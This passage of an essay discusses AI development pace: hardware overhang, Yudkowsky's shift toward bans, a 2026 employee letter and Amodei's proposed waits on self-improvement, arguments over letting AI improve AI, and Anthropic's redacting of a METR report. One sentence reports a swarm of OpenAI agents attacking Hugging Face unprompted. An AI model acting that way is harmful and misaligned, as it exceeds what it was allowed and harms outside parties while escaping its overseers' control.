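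Speeding up hardware to reduce the overhang works only if laboratories use the hardware gradually as it arrives, and if starting early doesn't also bring the final step forward. Neither a hardware bottleneck nor a software bottleneck gives a reason to do it. If hardware is the bottleneck, there is hardly any overhang to reduce, and faster chips bring the final step forward. If software is the bottleneck, faster chips enlarge the overhang, as Shulman and Sandberg's analysis implied.

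Bostrom reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. He argued that the faster chips improve, the less time programmers spend exploiting each generation, so an intelligence explosion is likely to begin with more computing power beyond the minimum it needs.

The overhang argument is better as a warning about badly designed pauses. If laboratories stopped training new models for two years while the supply of AI chips kept growing 3.3-fold a year, they would have about 11 times as much computing power when they resumed. Slowing chip production too, or lifting the pause in stages, would avoid most of the jump. So the argument supports steady use of existing computers, but not building new ones faster.

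People can also learn about safety from early systems. Amodei thinks the pause that some people proposed in 2023 made little sense, because models could not yet deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares studying their dangers then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers today's models a "gold mine" for safety research. If he is right, hastening the work had some value before such models existed, but an extra month is worth more now than it was then.

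### Yudkowsky's change of mind

When Yudkowsky wrote his plan for a seed AI at the turn of the century, he wanted it built as soon as possible. He feared that somebody would develop nanotechnology first and destroy humanity with it, so his case for haste was already about which technology should come first. He also expected a sufficiently intelligent AI to work out what was right and do it. On that assumption, such an AI would be safe without separate safety work, and delaying it would only let more people die.

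Yudkowsky gave up the assumption over the next few years. An AI can be extremely good at achieving a bad goal, and greater intelligence gives it no reason to switch to one its makers would prefer. In essays published in 2008, he described his horror at realising that his earlier project could have killed everyone if it had worked. The Singularity Institute turned to theoretical problems such as how a program could trust its successor. In 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, and in 2025 he and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

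*Why a research ban?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, also opposes indirect work, arguing that governments should ban research into more efficient AI algorithms. A single paper in 2017 made today's language models practical on specialised hardware. If another breakthrough let people train powerful AI on ordinary consumer hardware, governments would need far more intrusive controls to stop them, and those controls would fail sooner. Methods are very easy to copy, which once suited Yudkowsky's plan to spread AI tools among programmers but makes a dangerous method nearly impossible to take back.

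New hardware could cause a similar problem. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants to keep advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment out of China. Such controls are practical because few companies can make either. A good AI chip that older factories could produce would add to the world's computing power sooner, but it would also be much harder to track.

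A research ban would have serious drawbacks. Efficient algorithms also make AI cheaper for hospitals and schools, and a law prohibiting ideas would be hard to write. The ban makes sense if, as Yudkowsky believes, building superintelligence with anything like current methods would almost certainly kill everyone. Someone who thinks the risk is 5% would probably prefer a milder remedy.

### Pacing the frontier

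In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026) and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop these tools. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

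They wanted shared tools because a laboratory that stops alone gives up its lead, and its competitors may build the dangerous system anyway. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this problem. Dean Ball, who signed the letter, said in a comment quoted in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* that he and most signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". They expected that progress would otherwise become faster still.

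Amodei went further in September. He argued for slowing down because AI was speeding up its own development and because, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without being told to. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading laboratory, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Singh (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* that Altman and Elon Musk supported him.

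*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, called a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Amodei instead proposed a legal speed limit on self-improvement. Anthropic would start by waiting 14 days after training each frontier model before using it for research on better models. According to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026), he wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

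This rule targets the feedback loop by making each round take longer, as delayed neutrons did in Fermi's reactor, but it doesn't reduce how much each round adds. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days absurdly short. He supposes that once full self-improvement begins, AI would need six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. Under the proposed legal minimum, six waits would total 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two that Amodei said would make a real difference. Both totals are upper limits on the delay, because the previous model could go on helping with research during each wait.

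President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, both opposed a slowdown, according to the Indian Express. They are two of the people best placed to block one, and Nvidia sells the chips that a faster race requires. Trump's reason, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, was that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* also objected, calling Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold China back and preserve American dominance. A slowdown will be difficult to negotiate because the American government thinks it would give up its lead, while the Chinese government thinks it would protect that lead.

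### Should AI be allowed to improve AI?

Ball argues in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* that the dangers of self-improvement don't justify a ban on using AI to build better AI. The same abilities that could help someone design a poison could produce new materials and medicines. The software weaknesses that AI finds were already there, and hostile governments may already know about them. Every leading company also relies on AI for safety work, such as monitoring other AI agents and studying how models work, so a ban could make safety research much harder, perhaps impossible.

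Ball would still require outside evaluators, strong security, audits and public reports of dangerous incidents. He also opposes letting AI control the development of its successors, and supports laws against it. He is closer to his opponents than the argument about bans suggests, because they also want people to keep control. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has called for a ban on fully autonomous self-improvement, according to BOL News' *AI pioneer 'Yoshua Bengio' sparks alarm with call to ban AI self-improvement*. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, says such autonomy is probably "the worst idea in the history of humanity" in Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026).

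They disagree more about progress toward that point. Aguirre reads Anthropic's charts as showing research getting steadily closer to full autonomy, while Ball reads them as showing people using a tool more. Ball's safety argument is good, but it applies to both sides of the inequality above, since he admits that research into how models work can make them more capable as well as safer. An AI assistant for researchers passes Bostrom's test only if it helps safety more than it helps everything else, and laboratories could influence that by deciding which projects get the most agents and computing power.

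### The redacted evidence

Anthropic faced a similar question on a smaller scale when it decided how much of METR's roughly 100-page report to make public. Co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the heavy redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces. He said that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for outsiders to check, and called this a trade-off.

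This applies differential development to information, and the danger is plausible. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a method that doubles efficiency would advance a rival by three to four months.

Critics wanted to check the evidence. METR itself said the public had to rely on its judgment more than it considered ideal. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regretted losing the analysis of bottlenecks, which bears directly on whether the acceleration will continue. Salvaggio doubted the stated reason, and noted that Anthropic was about to sell shares and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. A report of rapid progress could attract investors, who could check it no better than anyone else.

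Secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead, whether or not it improves safety. The programmer Jeremy Howard objected to this kind of advantage in June, in a post quoted by Willison (2026). He argued that a laboratory that really wanted to slow self-improvement would stop using its best model for frontier research and give everyone else access to it. He thought the frontier would then stand still by definition, but a competitor could use the model to build a better one. Still, he was right that keeping the best model for one's own research concentrates power without slowing the leader.

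McCandlish's argument is a better reason to hide methods than to hide overall figures. A rival would learn little about how to go faster from a single figure for the yearly growth in Anthropic's software efficiency, but outsiders could use it to test whether progress had doubled. It is harder to decide whether to publish the analysis of bottlenecks, because competitors could also use a list of what is not holding Anthropic back to decide where to spend their money.
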